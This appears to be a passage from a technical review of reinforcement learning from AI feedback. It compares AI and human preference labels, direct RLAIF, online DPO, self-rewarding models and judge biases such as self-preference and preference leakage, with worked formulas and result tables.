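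Newer experiments with more reward models confirm that accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of the trained policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. *R-Align* (2026) found that label accuracy also correlated only weakly with policy quality for judges that write out their reasoning. A stricter score that also took the judge's reasons into account correlated much more strongly, at 0.947 on one benchmark. A judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, will keep rewarding that feature when it no longer correlates with quality.

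### Invented facts and run-on sentences

Lee and colleagues also read summaries from both policies and found most of them similar. The RLHF policy sometimes added plausible details that were not in the post, such as "I'm 20 years old" in a summary about a possible heart problem. The RLAIF policy was sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences, and it ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?", a question that was not in the posts.

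These patterns would fit a judge that checks facts more carefully than a hurried labeller but gives less weight to style. But the evidence for the patterns is thin. When people ranked summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy had produced them, the differences were not significant.

### The same comparison with GPT-4o

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on the same kinds of data with newer models. The dialogue data combined helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o labelled the pairs, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy was trained on those labels with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of people, compared the policy's outputs with those of the SFT baseline.

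| Labels used for training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human, after relabelling | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The researchers use the last row as their human baseline. They made it by training a reward model on all the human labels, then reversing every label that differed from the model's prediction, which changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. AI labels look clearly worse than this baseline on dialogue, but their differences from the original human labels are 1.8 and 0.2 points, small enough to be chance with about 4,000 test prompts per task.

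For summaries, this supports the original finding that the two kinds of label are about equally useful. For dialogue, it mostly shows that neither kind helped much in this set-up, since both policies performed about as well as the baseline. The relabelling also shows that the human data were noisy. Reversing a fifth or a quarter of the labels improved the policy, so many of the originals were probably mistakes or followed no consistent pattern.

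### Why simply mixing labels may not help

Lee and colleagues trained a summarisation reward model on both human and AI labels, but the resulting policy did no better than one trained on human labels alone. The combined-label policy beat the SFT baseline 71% of the time and the human-label policy 74%, not a significant difference. Evaluators liked the two equally in a direct comparison. Combining labels might still beat using either kind alone if their weaknesses differ. The team suggested trying far more AI labels than human ones, or starting with RLAIF and refining the policy with human labels afterwards.

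The difficulty is probably that human and AI labels contain different kinds of error. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as consistent but biased. Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large dataset, but a judge's preference for long answers does not, so training on more AI labels only reinforces that preference. The contrast is too simple, since human labellers like long summaries too, but it explains why a few human labels can have little effect when mixed with many AI ones.

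Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Their method has the judge label the human-labelled pairs as well, and then trains the policy on

loss = L(AI pairs, AI labels) − [ L(human pairs, AI labels) − L(human pairs, human labels) ]

where L is the average DPO loss. Suppose a policy that favours long summaries has a loss of 0.50 on the human-labelled pairs when the judge's labels count as correct, and 0.60 when the human labels do. The judge's labels make this policy look better than it is by 0.10, so the method adds 0.10 to its loss on the large AI-labelled set. A policy that people like more than the judge does gets a reduction instead. The method also gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones, because the two sets often come from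 different models.

The team tested the correction on summaries, using a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, that they had deliberately biased towards length. One label in five came from a trusted source. As scored by Claude Haiku 5.5, the policy trained on the mixed labels without correction beat the reference summaries 71.8% of the time. The correction raised this to 74.6%, less than a third of the way to the 81.6% achieved with only trusted labels. When only 5% of the labels were trusted, the correction raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%.

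However, the trusted labels for summaries also came from Claude Haiku 5.5, which stood in for people. The experiment shows that the method can reduce a known bias relative to another model's preferences. Human labellers would add noise and disagreement, and a real judge's biases would be harder to identify.

*ABC-Align* (2026) cites a proof that an unbiased correction like this can't reduce the number of trusted human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. This holds however many AI labels are available.

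Cai and colleagues worked out when AI judgments stop being useful in a simpler problem, ranking a fixed set of N items such as chatbots. With n human comparisons, the expected error is approximately

human comparisons only: (N − 1) / 2n

guided by AI judges: d / 2n + Δ

Here d is the number of patterns taken from the judges' preferences, and Δ is the error that remains because those patterns cannot fully express what people prefer. The judges help while n, the number of human comparisons, is below (N − 1 − d) / (2Δ). With 21 chatbots (N = 21), one shared pattern (d = 1) and Δ = 0.01, the limit is 950 comparisons. Above that, the human data do better alone. The formula does not carry over directly to a reward model, which has to score an unlimited number of new answers instead of 21 fixed items, but AI labels are still most useful when human labels are scarce.

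### Sending only some pairs to people

Human labels may also go further if people judge only the pairs on which the AI is likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues built their method, RLTHF, on this idea. It works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The method sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
3. It keeps the labels with strong agreement and reverses those with the strongest disagreement. People label a batch of pairs from just above that reversed group, where mistakes are common but the right answer is less clear.
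4. A new reward model trains on the kept labels and the human ones, with each human label repeated four times so that it isn't drowned out.

The rounds use a quarter of the data, and the last reward model then relabels the whole dataset. Human labels for 6% of the dialogue pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries, labels for 7% of the pairs (about 6,500) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The final policies beat the SFT baseline 58.1% of the time on dialogue and 62.3% on summaries, both higher than with any of the labels in the earlier table. When people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs instead, the win rates were 52.5% and 59.8%. Without any human labels, repeated rounds barely improved the reward model.

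The result is promising, but nobody labelled new pairs for it. Whenever the method called for a human label, it used the stored one, after the relabelling described above. Those labels are unusually consistent because a reward model had already reversed the ones that did not fit. Accuracy was also measured against the relabelled data.

Real annotators would probably do worse on the pairs this method sends them. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) examined this kind of difficulty in grammar correction, with three AI verdicts and four human annotators per pair. The AI verdicts matched the human consensus in 77.4% of cases when they were unanimous and 57.9% when they were split. The annotators also agreed with one another less on the split pairs. A developer who sends those pairs to people may need several labels for each, which would reduce the saving.

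Other methods give the human labels to the judge. For each new pair, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) finds similar pairs that people have already labelled and adds them to the judge's prompt as examples. Worked examples mostly made PaLM 2 a worse judge, but it was given the same few for every post. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how AI agents handle private information, shows the judge what two to six people wrote about earlier answers to the same prompt, including which details they thought had leaked.

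### Where judges and experts disagree

AI labels may work unusually well for summaries and everyday dialogue, because a general-purpose judge can already predict fairly well what people want from them. *LLMAdBench* tests a less familiar preference, where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. Qwen3-8B was the weakest judge before training, but after DPO on the human labels it was significantly better than frontier models that were only prompted. The human labels therefore contained a pattern that a small model could learn and that the larger models did not apply when prompted.

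For fiction, *StoryAlign* (2026) found that reward models were much less accurate at identifying the preferred story when a person had written it and a language model had written the other than when models had written both. Training against such a reward model could make a policy's stories less like the ones people prefer.

Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. That is sensible where experts agree, but the three psychiatrists studied by Jafari, Rust and colleagues in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) often did not. They used the same rubric to rate 360 AI answers to mental-health messages on eight factors. Their reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

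The disagreement reflected different clinical approaches rather than carelessness. On some factors, one psychiatrist consistently gave higher ratings than another, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put immediate safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. An average of their scores would match none of these approaches, and Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve the disagreement. An AI judge could apply any one of the three approaches consistently if its rubric described it, but someone would still have to choose the approach.

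## Direct RLAIF: the judge's score as the reward

In canonical RLAIF, the judge is used only before reinforcement learning starts, and a reward model then scores everything the policy writes. Direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF), which Lee and colleagues introduced in the same study, drops the reward model and uses the judge to score each answer during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from canonical RLAIF with a judge of the same size, though the experiment doesn't show which of several possible reasons explains this.

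### How a reward model goes stale

A reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled answers. As the policy trains, its answers become less like that set, and the reward model has to score kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues call this problem staleness. Suppose the labelled summaries run from 20 to 40 words, and the more detailed ones tend to be better. The reward model may learn that detail is good, which is true within that range. If the policy then starts writing detailed 80-word summaries, it will get high scores that no label supports.

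Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish this gradual shift from an initial one, which arises when a different model wrote the labelled answers. The Google summarisation experiments had both. Older OpenAI models had written the labelled summaries, and the two summaries in a pair often came from different policies, so even PaLM 2's first summaries differed from the text used to train the reward model.

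A developer can periodically train a new reward model on the policy's latest answers, but this is slow. D-RLAIF avoids the retraining by having a general-purpose judge score each new answer. The judge didn't learn its preferences from one set of summary pairs, so there is no such set for the policy to drift away from. However, the judge can still overrate odd text, and the policy can learn to write it.

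### From ten probabilities to one reward

The procedure has five steps:

1. The policy writes an answer to a training prompt.
2. The judge receives a short instruction, the prompt and the answer. For summaries, the instruction casts it as an expert rater and asks for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). The text ends with "SCORE:".
3. The training program reads the judge's probability for each of the ten scores and rescales them to sum to one.
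4. It computes the expected score, s = Σ i · P(i), where i runs from 1 to 10.
5. It rescales s to between −1 and 1 and uses the result as the reward.

Lee and colleagues give only the range for the last step. If the rescaling is linear, the formula is

reward = (2s − 11) / 9

which turns a score of 1 into −1 and a score of 10 into 1. The table applies it to two invented answers.

| Answer | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Expected score | Reward |
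|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.27 |

The most likely score is 7 for both answers, so a judge that wrote down its score would reward them equally. The expected score keeps the slight preference for A, as the mean did in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The difference is only 0.09, but with the team's KL weight of 0.05, the formula behind DPO implies that the ideal policy would raise the odds of writing A rather than B five- or sixfold.

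Some tokenisers split numbers into digits, so that "10" becomes "1" followed by "0". A program that reads only the judge's next token then can't distinguish a score of 10 from a score of 1, so it must also read the token after that.

Judges also tend to give most answers the same score. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) generated judgments as training examples and discarded some of those that gave 4 out of 5 because there were too many. When scores bunch together, the reward varies little between answers and the policy learns slowly, as Razin and colleagues showed for reward models.

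### What people preferred

To save compute, the team used the smallest judge, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which was the same size as the policy. For comparison, they also ran canonical RLAIF on summaries with this judge, which they call same-size RLAIF. The table shows how often people preferred the first policy.

| Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: d-RLAIF against SFT baseline | 74% | 65% |
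| Summaries: same-size RLAIF against SFT baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries: d-RLAIF against same-size RLAIF | 60% | 56% |
| Helpful dialogue: d-RLAIF against SFT baseline | 66% | not given |

The uncorrected 60% in the direct comparison differs significantly from an even split. Canonical RLAIF with the largest judge beat the baseline 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on dialogue, and D-RLAIF with the smallest judge did at least as well. But nobody compared those two policies directly, and a difference of a few points between separate evaluations is weak evidence that one is better.

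The team did not test d-RLAIF on harmful requests, where some judges might refuse to give a score. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 models as judges of harmlessness in *Direct Advantage Regression*, but left out the results because the models' safety training produced so many invalid verdicts.

### Why d-RLAIF may have won

Lee and colleagues say their two summarisation policies differed only in the reward function. They suggest d-RLAIF did better because it avoids two problems with a reward model, which goes stale and copies the judge's preferences imperfectly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since removing the reward model removes both problems.

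There is some evidence against the second one. The reward model trained on the smallest judge's labels matched human preferences on 66.4% of held-out pairs, while the judge matched them on 62.7% of the pairs used to test judges. The two tests used different pairs, but the judge's was probably easier because it included only pairs on which people had been confident. The reward model may therefore have been more accurate than the judge it learned from. This is possible because averaging over both orders gives a label near 0.5 when the judge chooses by position, so the reward model learns mainly from the pairs with a clear preference. With PaLM 2 Large, the reward model was less accurate than the judge.

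D-RLAIF also avoids position bias, because the judge scores one summary at a time. In same-size RLAIF, the same judge had to compare two summaries, and its choice depended strongly on their order.

He and colleagues tested ten judges on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, with 1,000 pairs of answers for each task. In all 28 combinations of judge and task with valid results, the judge matched the human choice more often when it scored the answers separately than when it compared them. On summaries, for example, Qwen2-72B matched 75.0% of human choices with separate scores and 71.4% with comparisons. When comparing, it agreed with people about 85% of the time if the summary they preferred came second, but only 58% if that summary came first.

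This probably overstates the advantage of separate scores over Google's labels. He and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the verdicts in the two orders, while Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities before taking a verdict, which can give the right choice when the two orders conflict. Whole-number scores also often tie, and the agreement figure depends on how one counts the ties.

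The prompts also differed. The same-size judge had the detailed rubric and reasoned before choosing, while the scoring prompt for d-RLAIF included neither the rubric nor a reasoning step. Leaving out the reasoning may not have hurt d-RLAIF, because the small judges tested by Wang and colleagues scored single answers better without it. The wording of a scoring prompt can also have a large effect. Yuan and colleagues tested one model with two five-point scales and measured how often it ranked pairs of answers as people had. It matched people on 65.1% of pairs with a scale that added a point for each quality of the answer, and on 26.6% with one that described five grades of quality. The second figure is far below chance, perhaps because ties counted as errors.

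Finally, a reward model's scores have no fixed range, while d-RLAIF's rewards stay between −1 and 1. With the same KL weight, the two policies may therefore have moved different distances from the baseline, which could affect their quality regardless of the source of the reward.

A cleaner experiment would train a reward model on the judge's single-answer scores, so that both methods used the same format and prompt. The researchers could then retrain it regularly on the policy's latest answers. If retraining closed the gap with d-RLAIF, staleness would be the likely cause. If the gap remained, the reward model would be learning the scores imperfectly.

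### The number of judge calls

D-RLAIF calls the judge whenever the policy writes an answer. Lee and colleagues don't report the number of calls, but the size of their datasets allows an estimate for summaries. The policy trained for eight epochs, or passes through the data, on about 95% of 123,000 posts. With one answer per post in each epoch, the totals are

canonical RLAIF: 92,000 pairs × 2 orders = 184,000 calls

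d-RLAIF: 123,000 × 0.95 × 8 ≈ 935,000 calls

D-RLAIF thus needs about five times as many calls. The ratio falls to about 2.5 if the canonical judge reasons first, because it then reads each prompt twice.

The small-judge version of d-RLAIF probably used less computing overall than canonical RLAIF, despite making more judge calls. Canonical RLAIF also has to score those 935,000 answers with its reward model, and a judge of the same size that writes no reasoning does about the same work for each score. The saving comes from skipping the labelling and the reward-model training. The comparison changes with a large judge, which canonical RLAIF uses only for the 184,000 labelling calls but d-RLAIF uses for every answer.

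Stored labels can also be reused. A developer who wants to try five learning rates can train all five policies against one reward model, but d-RLAIF has to call the judge again in every run. GRPO multiplies the calls further, and with a group of eight answers per post, the estimate rises to about 7.5 million.

### Direct RLAIF and DPO

DPO also works without a reward model, so it is easy to confuse with d-RLAIF. But DPO usually learns from stored preference pairs, so the policy gets no feedback on the answers it writes during training. D-RLAIF still uses reinforcement learning, and the judge scores every new answer. Several later methods fall between the two.

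| Method | Separate reward model | What the judge sees | Form of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical RLAIF | yes | stored answers | comparisons |
| DPO with AI labels | no | stored answers | comparisons |
| Online DPO | no | new answers at every step | comparisons |
| Self-rewarding models | no | new answers once per round | scores, turned into pairs |
| D-RLAIF | no | new answers at every step | scores |

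Guo and colleagues developed the online version of DPO. At each step, the current policy writes two answers, a judge compares them in both orders, and the DPO loss updates the policy. PaLM 2 Large was the judge and PaLM 2 Extra-Small was the policy. When people compared Reddit summaries from four policies, they preferred online DPO's 58% of the time, ordinary DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and canonical RLAIF's 3%. The remaining 26% were ties.

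This is better evidence for the value of fresh feedback than the d-RLAIF result, because the judge still compared pairs, so the gain can't come from dropping the comparison. It isn't conclusive either, because online DPO used a different training algorithm from canonical RLAIF, and its labels came from the judge, while ordinary DPO's came from humans. Ordinary DPO's win rate against the baseline, as judged by Gemini Pro, also dropped sharply after about 3,500 training steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

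Using the judge during training also makes the criteria easier to change, because changing them in canonical RLAIF requires new labels and a new reward model. When Guo and colleagues prompted their judge to prefer shorter answers, the policy's average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and its answers were still better than the baseline's.

He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 policy on feedback from the 72-billion-parameter version, using either scores or comparisons. Methods that used scores needed only a third to a fifth as many judgments as online DPO and similar methods. But the training algorithm mattered more than the form of the feedback. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the summaries, online DPO beat the reference 78% of the time. Among the methods that used scores, PPO won 66% of the time, a simpler policy-gradient method 80%, and the team's own method 98%.

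Their method, direct advantage regression, is a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. The policy writes four answers and learns to imitate each one with a weight that grows exponentially with its score relative to the others, up to a cap of 20. Leaving aside a second factor that limits drift, an answer only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap under the team's settings, while one equally far below gets a weight of 0.05. The policy therefore learns mostly from its own above-average answers.

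### A judge and a writer with the same weights

For helpful dialogue, the d-RLAIF judge, the starting policy and the SFT baseline were all the same checkpoint, or saved set of model weights. People therefore preferred the trained policy's responses to those of its judge in 66% of comparisons. Lee and colleagues call this strict self-improvement because the reward came from neither a stronger model nor human labels. The summarisation result doesn't qualify because the policy, unlike the judge, had first been trained on Reddit users' summaries.

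People still wrote the scoring prompt, supplied the conversations and helped choose the final version of the policy.

A model can learn from its own scores because writing and judging draw on its knowledge in different ways. When it writes, it has to choose each word before the rest of the answer exists. Asked for a three-day plan for Paris, it might put the Louvre on a Tuesday, when the museum is closed, even though it would give the right closing day if asked directly. When it judges, it reads the finished plan along with a question about how helpful and honest the plan is, and is more likely to apply that fact. The scoring prompt also directs it to consider whether an answer is good, while an untrained policy tends to write a typical answer.

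Reinforcement learning uses this difference. The policy samples varied answers, some better than its usual ones, and training on the judge's scores makes the better ones more frequent. The process adds no new facts, so if the model has wrongly learned that the Louvre closes on Mondays, its judgments will reinforce the mistake.

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared self-judging with stronger judges. For self-judging, a frozen copy of the starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, checked each answer against a list of criteria. A larger model then graded the trained policies. The table shows their scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

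| Judge during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 32.2 |
| Frozen copy of the policy | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 |

A judge about 20 times larger added only 1.4 points. This may be partly because the dataset supplied criteria for each question that already contained some of the medical knowledge, so the judge only had to check whether an answer met them.

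The method also used the judge's gradients to estimate how much each token of the answer had contributed to the verdict, and divided the reward among the tokens accordingly. Ordinary GRPO, which gives the whole answer one reward, reached 39.5.

### Self-rewarding models

A frozen judge gives steady feedback, but it can't improve along with the policy. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta, let both improve by using the current policy as its own judge in each round of training. They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, which they had checked against human rankings. Each round then had three steps:

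1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. It scores every answer out of 5 three times, with reasoning, and takes the average.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

The judge runs between training rounds, which takes less compute than running it at every step, but its feedback can be one round out of date.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
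|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model became a better judge without any further examples of judging, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to its better grasp of instructions. But human-ranked examples had already raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to nearly 79%, and self-training added only three points. The answers also more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, which decided the wins, may have favoured them for being longer. Human comparisons on 50 prompts also showed progress, although the researchers were the judges. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, and the team suggests that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

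*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of the whole answer. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve the feedback by making a model's internal reward signals agree with one another.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) directly trains the model's judging. Its researchers suspected that self-rewarding models soon stop improving because DPO improves their answers but does little for their judgments. They had Llama 3 8B judge each answer 11 times, then compare pairs of those judgments as a "meta-judge" and pick the more accurate one. The best and worst judgments became another set of DPO pairs. To keep answers from getting longer, the researchers chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred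 one.

| Round | Self-rewarding, with length control | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

These are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, starting from 22.9% for the original model. Length control kept the average answer at about 2,000 characters. Self-rewarding had almost stalled by the fourth round, while meta-rewarding gained another four points. The team had trained the judging only in the first two rounds, so the benefit seems to have lasted. However, the meta-judge is the same model as the judge, and if all 11 judgments share an error, it has no better one to choose. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that most self-improvement methods still train the answers rather than the judge.

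Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine why repeated rounds help. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, study models that fine-tune on their own answers after a check removes the bad ones. As a model improves, more of its answers pass the check, so it has more training data for the next round. The same loop explains why progress eventually levels off. Their theory assumes that the check is reliable, but a model's opinion of its own answers may not be.

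Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse self-rewarding training without an outside check. The reward in their proof is the log-probability the model gives its own answer, not a score from a judge with a rubric. They count a round as a failure if the model gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less. They prove that a single round can fail when the starting model spreads its probability over many answers, and that the influence of a poor start shrinks exponentially over further rounds. The theorem therefore explains how a model becomes more certain of its answers, and it would hold even if those answers were wrong.

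## AI preferences against AI demonstrations

Unlike self-rewarding models, which have to learn from their own judgments, most open models of 2023 could learn from a much stronger model, either by training on its preferences or by imitating its answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods and found that imitation did as well or better. This result is the strongest challenge to using AI preference labels, although later experiments narrow its scope.

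### Zephyr and its two sources of data

Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, was a typical target of the criticism. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained it without human annotation. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a set written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts and four answers to each from different models. GPT-4 had rated every answer on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, the team paired the answer that had the highest average rating with one of the other three, chosen at random.

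Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on the MT-Bench chat benchmark, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times larger and was trained by Meta on a great deal of human feedback. To check whether the preferences mattered, Tunstall and colleagues also fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers. The table shows the results after one pass through each dataset. AlpacaEval scores are win rates against an older OpenAI model.

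| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| GPT-3.5 dialogues, then imitation of top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| GPT-3.5 dialogues, then DPO on rated pairs | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Training on preferences scored 0.4 points higher on AlpacaEval than imitating the top-rated answers, a gain well within the margin of error. The top-rated answers came from a mixed pool of models, so the test did not show what would happen if the policy imitated GPT-4 alone. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on UltraFeedback as distillation from more capable models, since language models both wrote and graded the answers.

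### The same prompts with different teachers

Sharma and colleagues noticed that in such pipelines a weaker model, GPT-3.5, wrote the demonstrations, while GPT-4 supplied the preferences. AI feedback might look effective only because it made up for a weak teacher. To test this, they took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations with answers by GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. They then trained several base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families in two ways:

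- **Imitation only:** fine-tuning on a teacher's answers to all the prompts.
- **Imitation and feedback:** fine-tuning on a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on a judge's preferences for the other 90%.

The first step used only 10% because Llama 7B improved quickly with the first demonstrations and very little after that. Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned student. This worked better than pairing two student answers, so the setup was favourable to AI feedback. The evaluation used AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, and the model that had labelled the training pairs judged the answers with the same prompt.

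When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most base models. The exception was Llama 7B, which gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts matched or beat this pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The same was true of Claude, and Llama 7B did worse with Claude in both roles than when it only imitated Claude.

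Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from using a stronger model, which could have helped at least as much by writing the demonstrations. A reported gain from AI feedback is hard to interpret without knowing where the demonstrations came from.

Preferences are not clearly cheaper either, because a language model has to read both answers to compare them. With a 200-token prompt and 300-token answers, judging a pair in both orders costs about $0.0032 at GPT-6 Sol's prices, and writing one new answer costs about $0.0034.

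### A bandit with 100 actions

Sharma and colleagues illustrated one possible explanation with a bandit, a simplified reinforcement learning problem in which the policy makes a single choice from a fixed set of actions. The bandit's 100 actions represent possible answers, sorted from worst to best. The teacher's choices centre around the 80th action and the student's around the 40th.

The imitating policy learns from 500,000 of the teacher's choices. For AI feedback, the student supplies 500,000 pairs of its own choices, and the true reward determines the winner of each pair. A reward model learns from these labels, and the final policy follows the formula behind DPO:

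π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( r(a) / β )

Here π₀(a) is the student's original probability of choosing action a, r(a) is the learned reward, and β is 0.1. The feedback improved the student, but imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward, even though the imitating policy's choices varied more.

For example, suppose the student's choices form a bell curve around action 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and the learned reward rises evenly from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best. The formula then moves the peak by only 10, to action 50. Lowering β to 0.025 would move it to 80 in theory. But only about 30 of the student's million sampled choices would be action 80 or higher, so the reward model would have almost no data on such actions, and the policy could exploit its errors.

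If the student's standard deviation were 20, the peak would reach 80 even with β at 0.1. Feedback thus works better when the student already produces some very good answers, and it cannot raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero, whatever the reward.

The bandit model fits the results with GPT-3.5 as the teacher, because none of those preference pairs contained an answer as good as GPT-4's. It does not explain why feedback added so little when GPT-4 was the teacher, because every pair in those experiments contained a GPT-4 answer.

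Another experiment suggests that the base model can limit how much a student gains from preference training. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of two student models. Llama 7B's win rate was 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral 7B's, while Mistral's was 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. The better answers in Mistral's data made little difference to Llama, perhaps because it could not learn much from any preferences.

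### Fixed pairs and missing teachers

All the preference pairs existed before DPO began, so the student got no feedback on the better answers it learned to write. Online DPO might have done better, as it did in Guo and colleagues' experiments on summaries. Another limitation is that Sharma and colleagues had no human ratings of their models.

They claim only that replacing people with AI in the usual preference pipeline may be a poor use of a strong model. They still consider AI feedback promising if the labels are accurate and the pairs include enough good answers. They also warn against applying the result to human feedback, because people often lack the time or knowledge to write excellent answers but can recognise them.

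The largest limit of imitation is that it needs a better teacher, which a laboratory training its strongest model does not have. When Lee and colleagues used one model as both judge and starting policy, imitating the judge would have meant the model imitating itself. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of self-imitation with Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 62.7. Training it with DPO to prefer those answers to a smaller model's raised the average slightly, from the original 63.9 to 64.3.

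### Judges that favour related models

Sharma and colleagues expected their evaluation to favour AI feedback, because the model that judged the results had also supplied the preferences used in training. But the same model had written the answers used to train the imitating policy, and some judges favour text like their own.

The simplest form of this bias is self-preference, in which a judge overrates its own answers. It varies widely between models. In *UDA* (2025), several models judged the same answers to Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests. The models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above the other judges' ratings. The other judges are an imperfect standard, since a model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses studies that use tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from real quality.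 It also cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family, even when the judges follow a rubric.

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models trained on its text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting students against one another. For each judge, the leakage score is

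(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

where the win rates belong to the student trained on that judge's answers. The final score is the mean for the two judges. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%, which in this symmetrical case means each judge gave its own student about 62%. The table shows how the score varied with the training method and the relationship between teacher and judge.

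| Training method | Judge's relation to the teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | same model | 23.6% |
| Imitation | same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
| Imitation | same family, more distant version | 2.8% |
| DPO on the judge's preferences | same model | 5.2% |

Imitation caused far more leakage than DPO did. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 may therefore have overrated the students that imitated it more than those that learned from its preferences. How much this affected their comparison is unknown, because the leakage was measured with different judges and students.

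The score is also limited because it measures only differences between judges. It was about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, which could mean that neither judge was biased or that both were biased towards the same student.

Part of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but 82% of the time a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer.

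Li and colleagues also tested remedies on pairs that people had judged. GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected one. Changing the prompt did not help, but adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

### Students that have little left to imitate

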